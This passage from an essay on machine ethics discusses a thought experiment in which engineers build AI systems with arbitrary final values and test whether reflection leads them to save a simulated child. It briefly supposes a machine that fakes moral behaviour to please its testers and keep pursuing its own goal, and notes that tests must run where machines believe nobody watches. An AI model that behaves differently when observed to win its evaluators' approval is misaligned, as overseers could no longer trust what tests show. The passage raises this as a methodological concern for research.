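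A machine that taught itself ethics the way AlphaGo taught itself Go would need some kind of score. Lu recounts that AlphaGo first learned with guidance from human play, and that later versions found new strategies by playing against themselves. The rules of Go specify who wins, but engineers would have to choose the score for ethics. If they gave the machine points for cooperation or for other people's welfare, they would be building in the values it was meant to find on its own. If they gave it no score and no goals, it would have no reason to do anything.

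The engineers could avoid this by building many machines with different final values, such as counting sand, calculating digits of pi or causing as much suffering as possible. Some would have to start very far from human values, since minds that start with similar values might agree anyway. All of them would need to be able to change their final values after reflection. The engineers would also have to give them different methods of reflection, because a single method could lead them all to the same values for reasons unrelated to morality.

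The machines would then study the world and reflect for as long as they could, and the researchers would place a simulated toddler on a simulated track. All the machines could probably predict what humans would say about this. To find out whether a machine itself thought it was wrong to leave the child there, the researchers would have to work out which of its words, if any, meant "wrong", without having taught it the word. They would also have to make sure the machine had nothing to gain from a rescue, because a clever sand-counter might guess what they were hoping for and save the toddler so that they would let it keep counting.

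Suppose machines that began by caring about sand, pi and suffering believed that nobody was watching. If they all went to save the child anyway, Yudkowsky would find that hard to explain. If they all left the child there, it would be hard to keep hoping that a machine will become moral on its own. But a realist like Chappell could say that he never expected them to save the child, because they began by caring about the wrong things.
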